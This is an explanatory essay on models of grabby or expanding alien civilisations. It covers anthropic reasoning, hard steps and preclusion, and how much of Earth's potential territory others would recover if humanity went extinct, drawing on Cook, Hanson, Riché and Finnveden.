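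He built preclusion into the model by multiplying the rate at which civilisations would appear by the fraction of space still unclaimed. Few civilisations like ours appear if life arises too rarely, or if it arises so easily that earlier civilisations have already taken the space where they would have appeared. Their number is greatest between these extremes, just short of the point where life arises so easily that the universe is too crowded for any to appear today.

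Cook then updated on four facts: humanity appeared 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, Earth had been habitable for about 4.5 billion years by then, it will remain habitable for about another billion, and we see no expanding civilisations. The table gives the resulting probability that we are alone in the observable universe.

| Approach | What gives a world more weight | Bullish | Balanced | Bearish |
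|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | Civilisations like ours | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| SSA, civilisations that have not expanded | Their share of all such civilisations | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, all observers | Their share of all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| ADT, total value | Copies of us that expand, times the territory each gets | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| ADT, average value | The same, divided by all territory taken | 70% | 89% | 94% |

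The ADT figures are not probabilities. They show how much a decision should depend on the case in which we are alone.

SIA makes rivals in our future nearly certain under every prior. Cook adds that if no expanding civilisation came from Earth, others would take most of the space it would have reached. An estimate published in 2025 uses a figure of 84 per cent for this share, taken from his graphs. Under SSA, a world gets no extra weight for containing many civilisations, so the many nearly empty worlds in his prior keep their weight. Someone who accepts the 85 per cent figure should expect most of the resources Earth leaves behind to stay unused.

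So the same astronomy and the same prior give opposite answers. The two ADT rows show that the disagreement is partly about values. If two people agree on every fact and follow the same decision theory, the one who cares about total value should still act as if there are rivals, and the one who cares about average value as if there are none.

ADT also removes the pessimistic result that Olson and Ord found. SIA counts every copy of us, including those that never leave home. When Cook applied ADT, he counted only the copies that go on to expand, because only their choices affect distant galaxies. Worlds where few civilisations expand therefore get no extra weight. With total value, the typical world has fairly few expanding civilisations, about 40 in a volume the size of Earth's reachable universe.

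Cook prefers the decision-theoretic approach, and finds total value more appealing than average value in a finite world. But he thinks the universe is probably infinite, which makes totals hard to compare, and some ways of dealing with infinity look more like averaging. This seriously complicates relying on the ADT row for total value.

Cook also uses two toy models to show how dealings between civilisations could change the answer. If rivals will probably fight over everything, even a person who cares about total value should give more weight to being alone, because war wastes resources in the crowded worlds. If trade is very profitable, a person who cares about averages should act as if there are rivals, because a civilisation could then influence how its trading partners use their resources too.

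### Why red dwarfs matter so much

The 85 per cent figure depends on whether planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life. Most of these stars are *red dwarfs*, which are small, dim and very common. A planet has to orbit close to a red dwarf to stay warm. At that distance, flares may strike the planet and one side may always face the star.

If planets around red dwarfs are sterile, humanity is a fairly typical civilisation even in a universe without rivals, because it lives near the kind of star that can support life, at about the time when life is possible. SSA then gives no reason to expect a deadline. But if those planets are habitable, a universe without rivals would eventually contain vast numbers of civilisations around red dwarfs, and ours would be very unusual. A deadline would make us more typical, so SSA favours a universe that has one.

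Cook writes that someone who is certain these planets can support advanced life should conclude that rivals most likely exist. His own tests show a weaker effect. When he spread his prior evenly over the other unknowns and required the longest-lived planets to last at least 30 billion years, the chance that we are alone was still 59 per cent. It fell to 40 per cent only when he also assumed that we might have failed to notice distant civilisations. In another test, he gave a limit on planet lifetimes below 10 billion years a prior probability of 0.3 per cent, but SSA favours short-lived planets so strongly that the update raised it to 55 per cent.

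Discovering life on a planet around a red dwarf would therefore be valuable evidence for people who use SSA or care about average value. Under SIA, or ADT with total value, rivals are almost certain whether or not we find such life.

### A crowded world and a sparse one

Cook describes two possible worlds in detail. The crowded one fits the evidence better than any other in a million random draws, under both SIA and SSA. The sparse one is a world that someone who uses ADT and cares about total value would bet on.

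| | Crowded world | Sparse world |
|---|---|---|
| Hard steps | 5 | 8 |
| Civilisations at our level that expand | 2.5% | 90% |
| Expanding civilisations per observable universe | 7,000 | 150 |
| Speed | 0.8c | 0.85c |
| Earth's share of its reachable universe | 0.1% | 31% |
| Expanding civilisations smaller than Earth's | 38% | about 80% |
| Typical wait before we see one | 1.5 billion years | 20 billion years |

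Red dwarfs have no inhabited planets in either world. In the crowded world, nearly all expanding civilisations start between 10 and 18 billion years after the Big Bang, and they already hold 22 per cent of the observable universe. Earth's would start in the middle of that period and end up slightly smaller than most, but it would almost certainly hold the whole Laniakea Supercluster, which has at least 100,000 galaxies.

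The reachable universe is about 4.5 per cent of the observable universe by volume. A region of that size contains about 315 expanding civilisations in the crowded world and about 7 in the sparse one. If they filled the region and shared it equally, each would get 0.3 per cent of it in the crowded world and 15 per cent in the sparse one. Earth's civilisation gets about a third of an equal share in the crowded world and twice an equal share in the sparse one, where it starts before most of its rivals. Compared with the crowded world, having fewer rivals in the sparse world makes Earth's territory roughly 47 times as large, and starting earlier relative to them makes it roughly another 7 times as large.

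Earth's share is therefore about 310 times as large in the sparse world. If someone values territory in proportion to its size, the sparse world matters more to their decisions unless the crowded world is more than 310 times as likely or contains more than 310 times as many copies of us that expand. So they can believe the universe is probably crowded and still have reason to plan mainly for a sparse one.

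In either world, observations are unlikely to settle the matter soon. Even in the crowded one, the chance that light from an expanding civilisation will first reach us within the next century is about one in 20 million.

### Whether humanity's date is surprising

Cook's figure of 85 per cent contradicts the conclusion of Hanson and colleagues, although both reasoned as if humanity were a random draw from civilisations that have not yet expanded. Cook thinks Hanson and colleagues mixed two reference classes.

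Hanson and colleagues estimated the number of hard steps by comparing Earth with other planets that stay habitable for about 5 billion years. They found that between three and eight steps would make the date we appeared typical. They used a wider comparison to show that we are early, which covered all civilisations, including those on planets that last for trillions of years.

Cook argues that using either comparison consistently removes the puzzle. Among short-lived planets, humanity is not especially early, because star formation is declining and all life on such planets will appear within about 50 billion years. When all planets are compared, almost everyone would live on a long-lived planet if there were many hard steps and long-lived planets were habitable. We live on a short-lived one, which is evidence that either there are few hard steps or long-lived planets are uninhabitable.

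Hanson answered in a blog post, *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* (2022). He accepts the last step of Cook's argument but says it repeats his own point, since he had always allowed that few hard steps or short-lived planets could explain why we appeared when we did. The deadline is a third explanation, and Cook finds many hard steps incompatible with long-lived planets in a simple example that has no deadline.

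Cook's full model does include a deadline, but Hanson objects that its priors largely decide the result. The balanced prior gives a 50 per cent chance that there is no more than one hard step, and a 50 per cent chance that planets last less than about 10 billion years, whereas their real median lifetime is about 5,000 billion years. Even with a prior that allows for longer lifetimes, about 60 per cent of the final weight is on worlds with less than one expanding civilisation per observable universe. Those worlds have too few civilisations to create a deadline, so they cannot show whether a deadline would solve the puzzle.

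Hanson is right about the priors, but a deadline only reduces the advantage of long-lived planets. Suppose planets became habitable 5 billion years after the Big Bang and expanding civilisations fill the universe at 20 billion. A planet around a long-lived star could have 15 billion years to produce a civilisation, three times as long as Earth. With six hard steps, it would be 3⁶, or 729, times as likely to succeed. It would still be surprising that we live near a short-lived star, though far less so than if planets around red dwarfs had trillions of years to produce a civilisation.

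Hanson also points out that Cook did not simulate civilisations blocking one another. Cook used Olson's formula for untaken space, so all civilisations that start on the same date get the same territory in his results. In reality, some would have closer neighbours than others. Hanson doubts that this makes much difference.

People who use SIA, or ADT with total value, don't need to settle this dispute, because they expect rivals even if humanity's date is unremarkable. For people who use SSA, the deadline is the main reason to expect any rivals.

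### Whether the steps were hard

In 2021 Hanson and colleagues knew of no published criticism of the basic idea that evolution on Earth passed some hard steps. A reader who commented on Hanson's post was less sure, because oxygen could build up in the air only after other elements had absorbed all they could. Life may therefore have had to wait for this process rather than for an unlikely event. The reader thought the evidence allowed anything from dozens of hard steps to one or none.

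In 2025, Mills and colleagues made a fuller case in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They proposed that there may be no hard steps and that humanity appeared when it did because Earth's environment became suitable for each stage in turn.

If they are right, long-lived planets lose most of their advantage. A planet that stays habitable for a trillion years would produce a civilisation once its environment was ready, perhaps after a few billion years, and the remaining time would add little. Humanity would no longer look very early, so the date of its appearance would be little evidence of a deadline.

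The estimates by Olson and Finnveden would still hold, because both assumed that civilisations appear several billion years after planets form. But civilisations at our level would probably be more common, and we would need another explanation for why none has arrived. The most likely one would be that very few ever expand.

### Whether civilisations expand, and whether they last

All these models assume that some civilisations expand and keep going. Hanson and colleagues argue from history that species, cultures and organisations tend to spread into new territory when they can, and that those which spread most come to dominate. Even if few civilisations expand, those few would have a disproportionate effect on the universe. Olson, like Armstrong and Sandberg, adds that a single launch would be enough.

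That reasoning fails if one civilisation can stop others from colonising. A commenter on *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, a post on Hanson's blog, imagines quiet aliens who are very good at coordinating across large distances. If they had appeared unusually early, they could have prevented colonisation throughout a huge volume. Armstrong and Sandberg's police probes would have the same effect. The galaxies around us would then look untouched, as they do, but no one, including humanity, could take more of them than the aliens allowed. Human extinction would therefore mean losing only the galaxies that the aliens would have let humanity take.

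The lower limits in Cook's priors also matter, because he assumed that at least 1 per cent of civilisations at our level expand. If the true figure were one in a billion, the universe could be full of civilisations like ours and still contain almost no rivals. Olson and Ord find that their argument makes no difference to someone who is certain from the outset that expansion is practically impossible or never happens.

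Expanding civilisations might also destroy themselves. Cook used his model to study vacuum decay, the hypothetical collapse of space that Stone worries about. In one example, only one civilisation in 1,000 triggers it, but about half of the universe is eventually destroyed because the collapse spreads at the speed of light and continues through other civilisations' territory. The danger ends after about 200 billion years, when cosmic expansion has moved the surviving regions too far apart for anything to cross between them.

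A collapse of this kind would also set a deadline for civilisations to appear. Cook notes that SSA would support it for the same reason that it supports expanding civilisations when long-lived planets are habitable: either would prevent the later civilisations that make humanity look early. The date when humanity appeared could therefore be evidence that something will prevent later life without being evidence that any civilisation will use the galaxies' resources.

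## 2025: when an early or a late arrival takes what nobody else would reach

In Cook's simulations, civilisations that start on the same date get the same average territory. But how much of a civilisation's territory would stay empty without it depends heavily on the order in which civilisations start. *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis* (Riché, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, sets out definitions for measuring this. The hypothesis is that other civilisations would take most of what Earth's civilisation left behind and use it about as well.

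### Actual, potential and precluded civilisations

Riché calls a civilisation *actual* if it expands, and *precluded* if it would have expanded had another not already held its home. Together, these are the *potential* civilisations. A civilisation that destroys itself in a war or chooses to stay at home is neither actual nor precluded, because it doesn't expand and no outsider stopped it.

We can work out how full the universe is from the actual civilisations alone, since only they take resources. To work out what would happen without one of them, we must also consider the civilisations it prevented from arising. Some of those would then appear, though usually not all, since the first to appear may prevent others.

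*Preclusion* also affects what astronomers can expect to see. *Life-hostile conditions in the early universe can increase the present-day odds* (2017) assumes that expanding life takes over habitable worlds where later life could have evolved, so the number of early civilisations affects the number of later ones. If we also assume that humanity arrived at a typical time, a more hostile early universe can improve our chances of finding civilisations in other galaxies today.

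Humanity's own status is still open. We know that nobody precluded us, but we don't know whether we will expand.

### Three measures of what one more civilisation adds

As civilisations become more common, they take more of the universe in total, but each newcomer adds less. Riché's *marginal saturation* is the extra amount taken when the density of civilisations rises slightly. Despite its name, a high marginal saturation means that the universe is mostly empty.

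Riché defines it in three ways:

- **For humanity**, it covers only the territory that Earth's civilisation would take.
- **For a whole world**, it covers everything, and the extra civilisation appears at a random place and time.
- **For correlated civilisations**, it covers the territory of everyone whose choices go along with ours, such as our exact copies.

Humanity's measure turns out to be the unique share. Let R_h be the resources that Earth's civilisation would take, and R_o the part of them that others would take in its absence. Now add civilisations exactly like Earth's at a density of one per million reachable universes, so that they almost never meet. The average amount taken per reachable universe rises by (R_h − R_o)/1,000,000. Dividing by the added density and by R_h gives

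(R_h − R_o)/R_h = 1 − R_o/R_h

R_o/R_h is the recovered share, q, so the result is 1 − q.

Riché argues that this is the measure to use for human decisions, because preventing human extinction adds a civilisation at a known date, in a place that nobody has taken yet. A civilisation added at a random place and time might land in occupied territory and contribute nothing, so Riché treats the figure for a whole world as a likely lower bound for humanity's. In Finnveden's results, the figure is about 2 per cent for a whole world and 36 per cent for humanity.

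The measure for correlated civilisations describes what the whole group would add. Riché says it can guide the group's collective choice but not humanity's. Someone who follows evidential decision theory could object. Suppose two neighbouring civilisations make the same decisions, and each would take over all of the other's galaxies if the other died out. Each then has a unique share of zero. But if both neglect the risk of extinction for that reason and both die out, all the galaxies stay empty.

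This problem does not arise with exact copies, because they are too far apart to replace one another. Cook's report for the Center on Long-Term Risk cites an estimate by the physicist Max Tegmark that your nearest exact copy is 10 to the power of 10²⁹ metres away. For exact copies, humanity's measure and the group's are therefore the same. If our choices are also correlated with those of civilisations that only resemble ours, some of those civilisations could be neighbours, and the objection stands.

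### If every civilisation started at once

Riché illustrates these ideas with a model whose assumptions he calls incorrect. Potential civilisations appear at random places, all at the same moment, and expand at the speed of light. None prevents another from appearing, because they all start before any has expanded.

Let D be the average number of potential civilisations per reachable universe. A civilisation can reach a given point only if its home lies in a sphere around that point with the volume of one reachable universe. On average, D civilisations can therefore reach each point. The chance that none can reach it is then e^−D, as in Olson's formula for untaken space, and the chance that exactly one can is D e^−D. This gives:

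- Fraction of space that at least one can reach: 1 − e^−D
- Fraction that at least two can reach: 1 − e^−D − D e^−D = 1 − e^−D(1 + D)
- Marginal gain, which is the rate at which the first fraction grows as D rises: e^−D

The marginal gain, e^−D, is the fraction of a newcomer's reachable sphere that nobody else can reach.

| D | At least one can reach | At least two can reach | Marginal gain | Newcomer holds | Newcomer's unique share |
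|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.005% | 99% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 63% | 26% | 37% | 63% | 58% |
| 3 | 95% | 80% | 5% | 32% | 16% |

The marginal gain falls about twentyfold as the density of civilisations rises from D = 0.01 (roughly one for every five observable universes) to D = 3 (about 65 in each). Riché calls a world "non civ-saturated" if the marginal gain is above 99 per cent, "redundantly civ-saturated" if it is below 5 per cent, and partially saturated in between.

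The last two columns are not in Riché's table, and they show a problem with it. He uses e^−D as humanity's measure in this model. But e^−D is a fraction of everything the newcomer *could* reach, whereas he defines humanity's measure as a fraction of what its civilisation would *take*. When everyone starts together at the same speed, each point goes to the nearest civilisation that can reach it, and a newcomer holds (1 − e^−D)/D of its sphere on average. Its unique share is therefore

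e^−D ÷ (1 − e^−D)/D = D/(e^D − 1)

At D = 3, the newcomer holds 32 per cent of its sphere. Nobody else can reach 5 of those 32 percentage points, so the unique share is 16 per cent of its holdings. Between D = 0.01 and D = 3, the amount a newcomer adds falls twentyfold, but its unique share falls only about sixfold. The comparison between preventing extinction and improving what survives depends on the unique share, so crowding changes that comparison less than Riché's table suggests.

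Cook gave Riché feedback on the post that contains this model. The post had no comments on LessWrong about seven months after it appeared, so few people seem to have checked the model in public.

### Why a very late start can matter

The model leaves out timing, which Riché thinks could reverse the practical conclusion. Suppose we knew that humanity would be one of the last civilisations to appear, in an almost full universe. A civilisation that starts so late can reach only a small region around its home. If earlier civilisations have not arrived there by then and never will, everything the latecomer takes would otherwise stay empty. Its recovered share is therefore zero, even though saturation close to 100 per cent might suggest that its extinction would waste almost nothing. Preventing that extinction is worth as much as it would be if there were no aliens.

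The condition that the others will never arrive is essential. If g(t) is again the fraction of space untaken at time t, a place that is free at time t will stay free forever with probability g(∞)/g(t).

The table gives the chance that a new civilisation's home would have stayed empty without it, on the assumption that civilisations will eventually take 95 per cent of the universe.

| Universe already taken when it starts | Chance that its home would stay empty without it |
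|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05/0.90 = 6% |
| 90% | 0.05/0.10 = 50% |
| 94% | 0.05/0.06 = 83% |

Starting late raises the unique share here, because most of the civilisations that could ever reach the place would have done so already. But if the universe eventually fills up completely, g(∞) is zero and the chance is zero on every date. Riché's argument therefore works only if some gaps are never filled.

### Three civilisations on a line

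An example with invented numbers shows how early and late starts affect the unique share. In it, space is a line and all civilisations expand at the same speed. The first to start can travel 10 units in each direction before the expansion of space stops it. Later ones can travel only as far as the first still has left to go, so a civilisation that starts when the first has covered 4 units can cover 6.

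Civilisation A starts first, at position 0. With no rivals, it holds everything from −10 to 10, or 20 units. By the time civilisation P would have started at position 3, A's front has reached 4, so A has precluded P. Without A, P would have spread 6 units each way, from −3 to 9, and taken 12 of A's 20 units. The remaining 8 units, or 40 per cent, are A's unique share.

Civilisation L starts much later, at position 17, when it can travel only 3 units. It holds 6 units, from 14 to 20. A can't get past 10, so L's unique share is 100 per cent. L has the higher unique share, but A adds more territory, 8 units compared with L's 6.

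If we add civilisation C, which starts at position 8 when A's front is at 4, the two fronts meet at 6. C's other front reaches 14, so C holds 8 units. Without C, A would have taken the 4 units from 6 to 10, so C's unique share is 50 per cent.

C also changes the result for A, which now holds only the 16 units from −10 to 6. If A were absent, P and C would start at the same time, meet at 5.5 and together cover everything from −3 to 14, including 9 of A's 16 units.

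| | Distance it can travel | Territory | Others would recover | Unique share | Unique amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (early) | 10 | 16 | 9 | 44% | 7 |
| C (middle) | 6 | 8 | 4 | 50% | 4 |
| L (late) | 3 | 6 | 0 | 100% | 6 |

L has the highest unique share and A the lowest, but A adds the most territory and C the least.

Preclusion explains most of A's low share. If P could never have evolved, only C would have spread into A's territory, reaching only the 4 units nearest to it, and A's unique share would have been 75 per cent instead of 44. A precluded civilisation would have started in the middle of the territory, so it could have reached more of it than a neighbour coming in from the edge. An early civilisation tends to preclude more civilisations because it holds more space for longer.

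L's perfect score depends on where it starts as well as when. When L starts at position 17, C's front is at 11, 6 units away. Each can travel 3 more units, so they only just touch. If L had started at 15, it would have met C at 13 and held 5 units, one of which C would have taken anyway, so its unique share would have been 80 per cent.

L could even take only what others would have reached. If it started at 14, with C's front at 11 and another rival's front at 17, it would hold the 3 units from 12.5 to 15.5. Without L, the two rivals would have met at 14 and filled the gap. A latecomer can be sure that all its territory is unique only if every rival front is at least twice as far away as the distance the latecomer can still travel, and nobody else starts nearby later.

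### The same trade-off in three dimensions

Olson's 2017 formulas for an older and a younger civilisation show that the condition for two fronts never to meet is the same in three dimensions. If the fronts do meet, the boundary is a hyperboloid, a surface that curves around the younger civilisation's territory.

The formulas become simpler if the older civilisation is so large that its front is almost flat. Let x be the distance from the younger civilisation's home to that front when it starts, divided by the distance it can still travel. Comparing what it holds with what the older civilisation would have taken gives

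unique share = 4x(3 − x)/(12 − x²), for x up to 2

The share is 10 per cent when x is 0.1, 43 per cent when x is 0.5, 73 per cent when x is 1 and 100 per cent when x is 2.

Suppose two civilisations in different parts of the universe each start 3 billion light years from such a front. One starts early enough to travel another 12 billion light years, while the other can travel only 3 billion.

| | Early start | Late start |
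|---|---|---|
| Distance it can travel (billion light years) | 12 | 3 |
| Territory (Gly³) | 1,350 | 78 |
| Unique share | 23% | 73% |
| Unique amount (Gly³) | 311 | 57 |

The late starter's unique share is about three times the early starter's, but it adds less than a fifth as much territory. These figures exclude preclusion, which would probably lower the early starter's share further, since more civilisations could have arisen in its much larger territory.

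Real civilisations would hop from galaxy to galaxy instead of spreading as smooth spheres, but Olson found that this makes little difference. He used the positions of 44,215 galaxies from a large computer simulation of the universe and let probes travel up to 60 million light years at a time. On average, the shortest routes were only about 1 per cent longer than straight lines.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk report, travel between groups of galaxies becomes impossible by around 150 billion years. A civilisation that starts after that, the most extreme latecomer, can take only its own group. If no other civilisation has reached the group by then, none from outside ever will, so the latecomer's unique share is 100 per cent unless another civilisation later arises within the group. But the Local Group contains only a little over 50 galaxies, compared with about 20 billion in the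 universe reachable from Earth today.

### Where humanity probably stands

Humanity is not late in the sense Riché's argument requires. A probe that leaves today at a steady 0.8c can still cover about 12.4 billion light years. For rivals' fronts to reach none of Earth's territory, the nearest front would have to be about 25 billion light years away. An almost full universe would not have a gap that large. Olson's 2020 figures also showed that a region that is empty now can fill up later.

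Riché nevertheless uses lateness to explain why Finnveden found a recovered share of only 64 per cent in a universe that is 98 per cent saturated. Finnveden assumed that civilisations typically take as long to appear as ours did, so humanity arrives near the middle of the order when civilisations are common. According to Riché, the recovered share would be about 98 per cent if humanity were by far the first and zero if it were by far the last.

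This can't be the main explanation, because Finnveden's median case has the same timing and a recovered share of almost 100 per cent. His average is lower because it includes nearly empty universes.

It is harder to tell whether humanity is early or somewhere in the middle. Under Cook's priors, humanity is "somewhat but not incredibly early" before he takes preclusion into account. Part of the uncertainty is about when the universe became habitable. The studies that the Center on Long-Term Risk report cites disagree widely:

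- One argues that life was possible as early as 10 million years after the Big Bang.
- Another concludes that gamma-ray bursts made the universe too dangerous for intelligent life until about 5 billion years ago.
- A third is more optimistic, because life could have survived such events underground or beneath an ocean.

If the universe was hostile for a long time, few civilisations can have had a large head start on us. Cook gives an example in which the early universe is almost uninhabitable and every civilisation at our level expands at the speed of light. About 380 expanding civilisations then appear per observable universe. Earth's gets 24 per cent of its reachable universe, and only 6 per cent of the expanding civilisations end up larger than Earth's. Earth's civilisation also has a middle or early start in his two sample worlds.

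A middle or early position seems most likely, so Riché's exception for latecomers gives humanity little reason to expect a high unique share. An early start could give Earth's civilisation a large territory, but in a crowded universe others would mostly have filled that territory without it. If rivals are rare, both its territory and its unique share could be large. Many of the civilisations that would determine the unique share do not exist yet, and some would arise only if Earth's civilisation never took the places where they would begin. Astronomers can't search for them, so any estimate of the share that others would recover must rely on models of how often civilisations appear.

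## 2025: the estimate that others would recover 84 per cent

Riché began his series in January 2025 and published a first estimate of the recovered share that March. His best guess was that other civilisations would eventually take 84 per cent of what Earth's civilisation would have taken, and his conservative figure was 64 per cent. He took the lower figure directly from Finnveden's results and measured the higher one on graphs in Cook's report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, without running a new simulation.

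Both figures are averages over many possible worlds, so they depend heavily on which worlds count for more.

### Four ways to weight possible worlds

Let D again be the number of potential civilisations per reachable universe. Each value of D has a probability, P, and a decision weight, W, which measures how much our choices would matter if that value were the true one. If q is the recovered share at each density, then

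average q = Σ P(D) W(D) q(D) ÷ Σ P(D) W(D)

Riché considers four ways to set W. Three invented worlds, equally likely at the outset, show how they differ.

| | Nearly empty | Moderate | Crowded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisations per reachable universe | 0.001 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Share of its reachable universe that each takes | 100% | 40% | 0.1% |
| Recovered share | 0% | 70% | 100% |
| Chance that a civilisation at our date sees an empty sky | 100% | 100% | 0.2% |

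With *no copies*, only our own territory counts. A lone civilisation takes the most territory, so this weighting favours the nearly empty world. The crowded world gets almost no weight, because we would get very little territory there and would probably have seen another civilisation by now.

With *exact copies*, the territory of every copy of us counts. The nearly empty world has few copies, so it loses almost all its weight. The crowded world has many civilisations, but few of them see an empty sky, as a copy of us must, and those few get little territory. The moderate world's weight is 2 × 0.4 × 1, or 0.8, and the crowded world's is 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.002, or 0.002.

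*Approximate copies* are as similar to us as possible, except that they may appear at any date. They don't have to find an empty sky 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, so worlds with many civilisations keep their weight. A world's weight rises with the density of civilisations until they take all of space, and then stays level.

The widest group contains everyone who shapes an expanding civilisation. Riché defines them as the smallest group in each civilisation whose characteristics provide 80 per cent of the available power to predict that civilisation's impact. He suggests that on Earth they might be the ten most influential people in AI, or the top 10,000. Across all civilisations, these people account for all the territory taken, so the weight follows the same pattern as for approximate copies.

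| Who counts | Weight on nearly empty | Weight on moderate | Weight on crowded | Average recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copies | 71% | 29% | about 0% | 20% |
| Exact copies | 0.1% | 99.6% | 0.2% | 70% |
| Approximate copies | 0.1% | 44% | 56% | 87% |
| All who shape expansion | 0.1% | 44% | 56% | 87% |

The figures of 64 and 84 per cent are both based on exact copies. Riché gives no numbers for the two wider groups and says only that the recovered share is probably higher.

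The wider groups probably do not help his case, though. They include neighbouring civilisations, which would tend to neglect extinction risk whenever we did, and so might not survive to recover our galaxies. The higher recovered share does not account for this and reflects only the extra weight on crowded worlds.

### How he got 64 and 84

Riché reviewed estimates of how common expanding civilisations are and found three that gave a usable range of probabilities. He converted them to the number of civilisations per observable universe once all have appeared, assuming that none dies out. To do this, he measured pixel positions on published graphs and extended some curves with straight lines.

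He judged that Sandberg and colleagues' estimate was plausibly on the high side and that Finnveden's was the lowest because of its pessimistic prior for the origin of life. He preferred Cook's balanced prior because it includes evolutionary steps that take time, whereas the other two treat each step as one that a planet either passes or fails.

The 64 per cent is Finnveden's own average. It already counts each copy's territory, so Riché could use it unchanged.

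Deriving the 84 per cent took more work. Cook had published a cumulative curve showing how much of the decision weight lies at or below each value of what Riché takes to be the unique share. The average share equals the area between the curve and the top of the graph. For example, if half the weight were at zero and half at 0.32, the curve would stay at one half until 0.32 and then jump to one, so the area above it would be 0.5 × 0.32, or 0.16.

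Riché judged the average by eye to be about 0.18, then measured the area in pixels and got 0.16. Subtracting 0.16 from one gives 84 per cent. He used the version of the graph that assumes we would have seen expanding civilisations from afar, which gives a lower recovered share than assuming only that none has arrived. The same method gave 90 per cent with the graph for SIA. That figure is higher because under SIA each copy counts the same regardless of its territory, so worlds where each copy gets a lot of space lose their extra weight.

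An error of a few pixels matters little here compared with what the graph measures. In his review of earlier work, Riché describes the 84 per cent as the share of everything Earth's civilisation *could reach* that others could reach too. In his estimate, he treats it as the share of what Earth's civilisation *would take*. Cook writes only that others would expand into "most of the volume", which fits either description.

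In Finnveden's results, the two quantities are 98 and 64 per cent. If only Earth can reach 16 per cent of its region, and it would take half of the region, then 16/50, or 32 per cent, of what it would take is beyond the reach of others, and they would recover the other 68 per cent. The true recovered share in Cook's model could therefore be well below 84 per cent.

Finnveden's prior for the origin of life is very pessimistic, but that explains little of the gap between 64 and 84 per cent, because moving the prior's median by 100 powers of ten barely changed his results once he counted copies. The gap must come mostly from something else, such as when civilisations appear or what the two figures measure. The 64 per cent estimate is also not a lower bound, even if it is called "conservative", since Finnveden's own variations ran from 49 to 81 per cent.

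### If only our own effects count

Without copies, Riché puts the recovered share at no more than about 1 per cent on Finnveden's prior and 50 per cent on Cook's, and says that someone who counts only direct effects can probably ignore the hypothesis.

He got these limits from the probability that there are fewer than three potential civilisations per reachable universe, which is about 99 per cent on Finnveden's prior and 50 per cent on Cook's. He used this probability as a rough minimum for the unique share. The cut-off is crude, since a region with two civilisations is not empty, but both priors spread over so many powers of ten that they put little probability near it. Lacki (2016), which he also reviewed, put the chance of a crowded universe at 18 per cent, with a range of 1.4 to 47 per cent depending on the prior.

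The recovered share could be far below these limits, because they leave out how much territory Earth gets. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that we are alone and would take our whole reachable universe, and a 50 per cent chance that we would take 1 per cent of it and others would recover all of that 1 per cent. On average, we would take 50.5 per cent of the reachable universe and others would recover 0.5 per cent of it, so the recovered share is about 1 per cent.

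Riché presents this as a disagreement between causal and evidential decision theory, but it depends just as much on beliefs. A person who combines CDT with SIA weights worlds the same way as someone who counts the territory of exact copies, and so also gets 84 per cent. The low figures apply to someone who rejects both SIA and the decision theories that have the same effect. They also apply, roughly, to someone who uses ADT but cares about average value, since Cook found that such a person should act mostly as if we are alone.

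### If we don't know which decision theory is right

Riché argues that the many people who are unsure between CDT and EDT should still use the higher figures, though he admits the argument is not fully rigorous. He suggests adding up an act's effects under both theories. EDT counts the effects of every copy, so if there are many copies, its total makes up most of the sum.

Suppose an altruist is 99 per cent confident in CDT and must choose between projects A and B. According to CDT, A is better by 10 units of value. According to EDT, B is better by one unit for each copy, and there are a million copies. A's expected advantage is 0.99 × 10, or 9.9 units, and B's is 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,000 units, so the altruist should choose B.

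*The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, makes the general case for this kind of hedging. When two theories are not too far apart in probability and much more is at stake under one of them, the paper recommends the act that does best under that theory. It argues that, for altruists, the existence of others whose decisions correlate with their own raises the stakes under EDT, so they should follow EDT even if they have significantly more confidence in CDT.

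The problem is that the size of the stakes then decides which theory to follow. If 10⁵⁰ copies exist, EDT would determine the choice even at a probability of one in a trillion, much as tiny chances of vast value threatened to dominate Bostrom's calculations. Requiring the two probabilities to be fairly close avoids the extreme cases, but then someone who finds EDT almost unbelievable has no reason to accept the wager.

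Adding the totals also requires a common unit. The sum counts a galaxy that an act saves the same as a distant galaxy that the act only indicates somebody else will save. A defender of CDT will say that the distant galaxy should not be in the sum, because the act does not cause it to be saved. Someone who acts on whichever theory they find most likely, instead of adding the totals, would use the low figures if that theory is CDT and they reject SIA.

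### Whether exact copies need to exist

EDT gives the higher figures only if somebody else's choice is correlated with ours. According to Riché, exact copies exist if the universe is infinite. In a finite universe, they exist in significant numbers only if it is large enough and its initial conditions take discrete values. If those conditions can vary continuously, he thinks there should be no exact copies.

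Present observations suggest that the universe is flat or nearly so, which means, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk report, that it is either large or infinite. But by Tegmark's estimate, the nearest exact copy of us is so far away that even a universe a trillion times wider than the part we see might not contain one.

An infinite universe contains infinitely many copies whether civilisations are common or rare, so we can't simply say that one infinite universe has more copies than another. Finnveden and Cook both count copies in a very large finite region and assume that the result also holds for an infinite universe.

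Perhaps copies don't need to be exact. Somebody with one extra hair would presumably make the same choice about extinction risk, and is much more likely to exist in a finite universe than an exact copy. The correlation weakens as the differences grow, but nobody has measured how quickly. SIA avoids the question because it compares how many observers like us each hypothesis predicts, and those numbers can differ even if we have no actual copies.

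### Another civilisation from Earth

All these figures assume that if humanity dies out, Earth never produces an expanding civilisation. Riché points out that Earth should stay habitable for another one to two billion years, and he thinks it plausible that life tends to become more intelligent and better at evolving. If so, another species might build an expanding civilisation, in which case human extinction would only delay expansion from Earth. Strictly, that outcome is not extinction as this debate defines it, but it reduces what is lost when humanity dies out.

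Let r be the chance that a second civilisation from Earth expands, and s the share of humanity's otherwise unique territory that it could still take. The recovered share becomes

q + (1 − q) × r × s

A delay of 100 million years puts only about 2 per cent of the reachable galaxies out of range, so s is about 0.98. The table shows the result for three starting values of q.

| Chance of a second civilisation | q = 1% | q = 64% | q = 84% |
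|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 68% | 86% |
| 50% | 50% | 82% | 92% |
| 90% | 88% | 96% | 98% |

The correction matters most to people who expect no help from aliens. It does not depend on the existence of copies or neighbouring civilisations, so it applies even under causal decision theory (CDT) in an otherwise empty universe.

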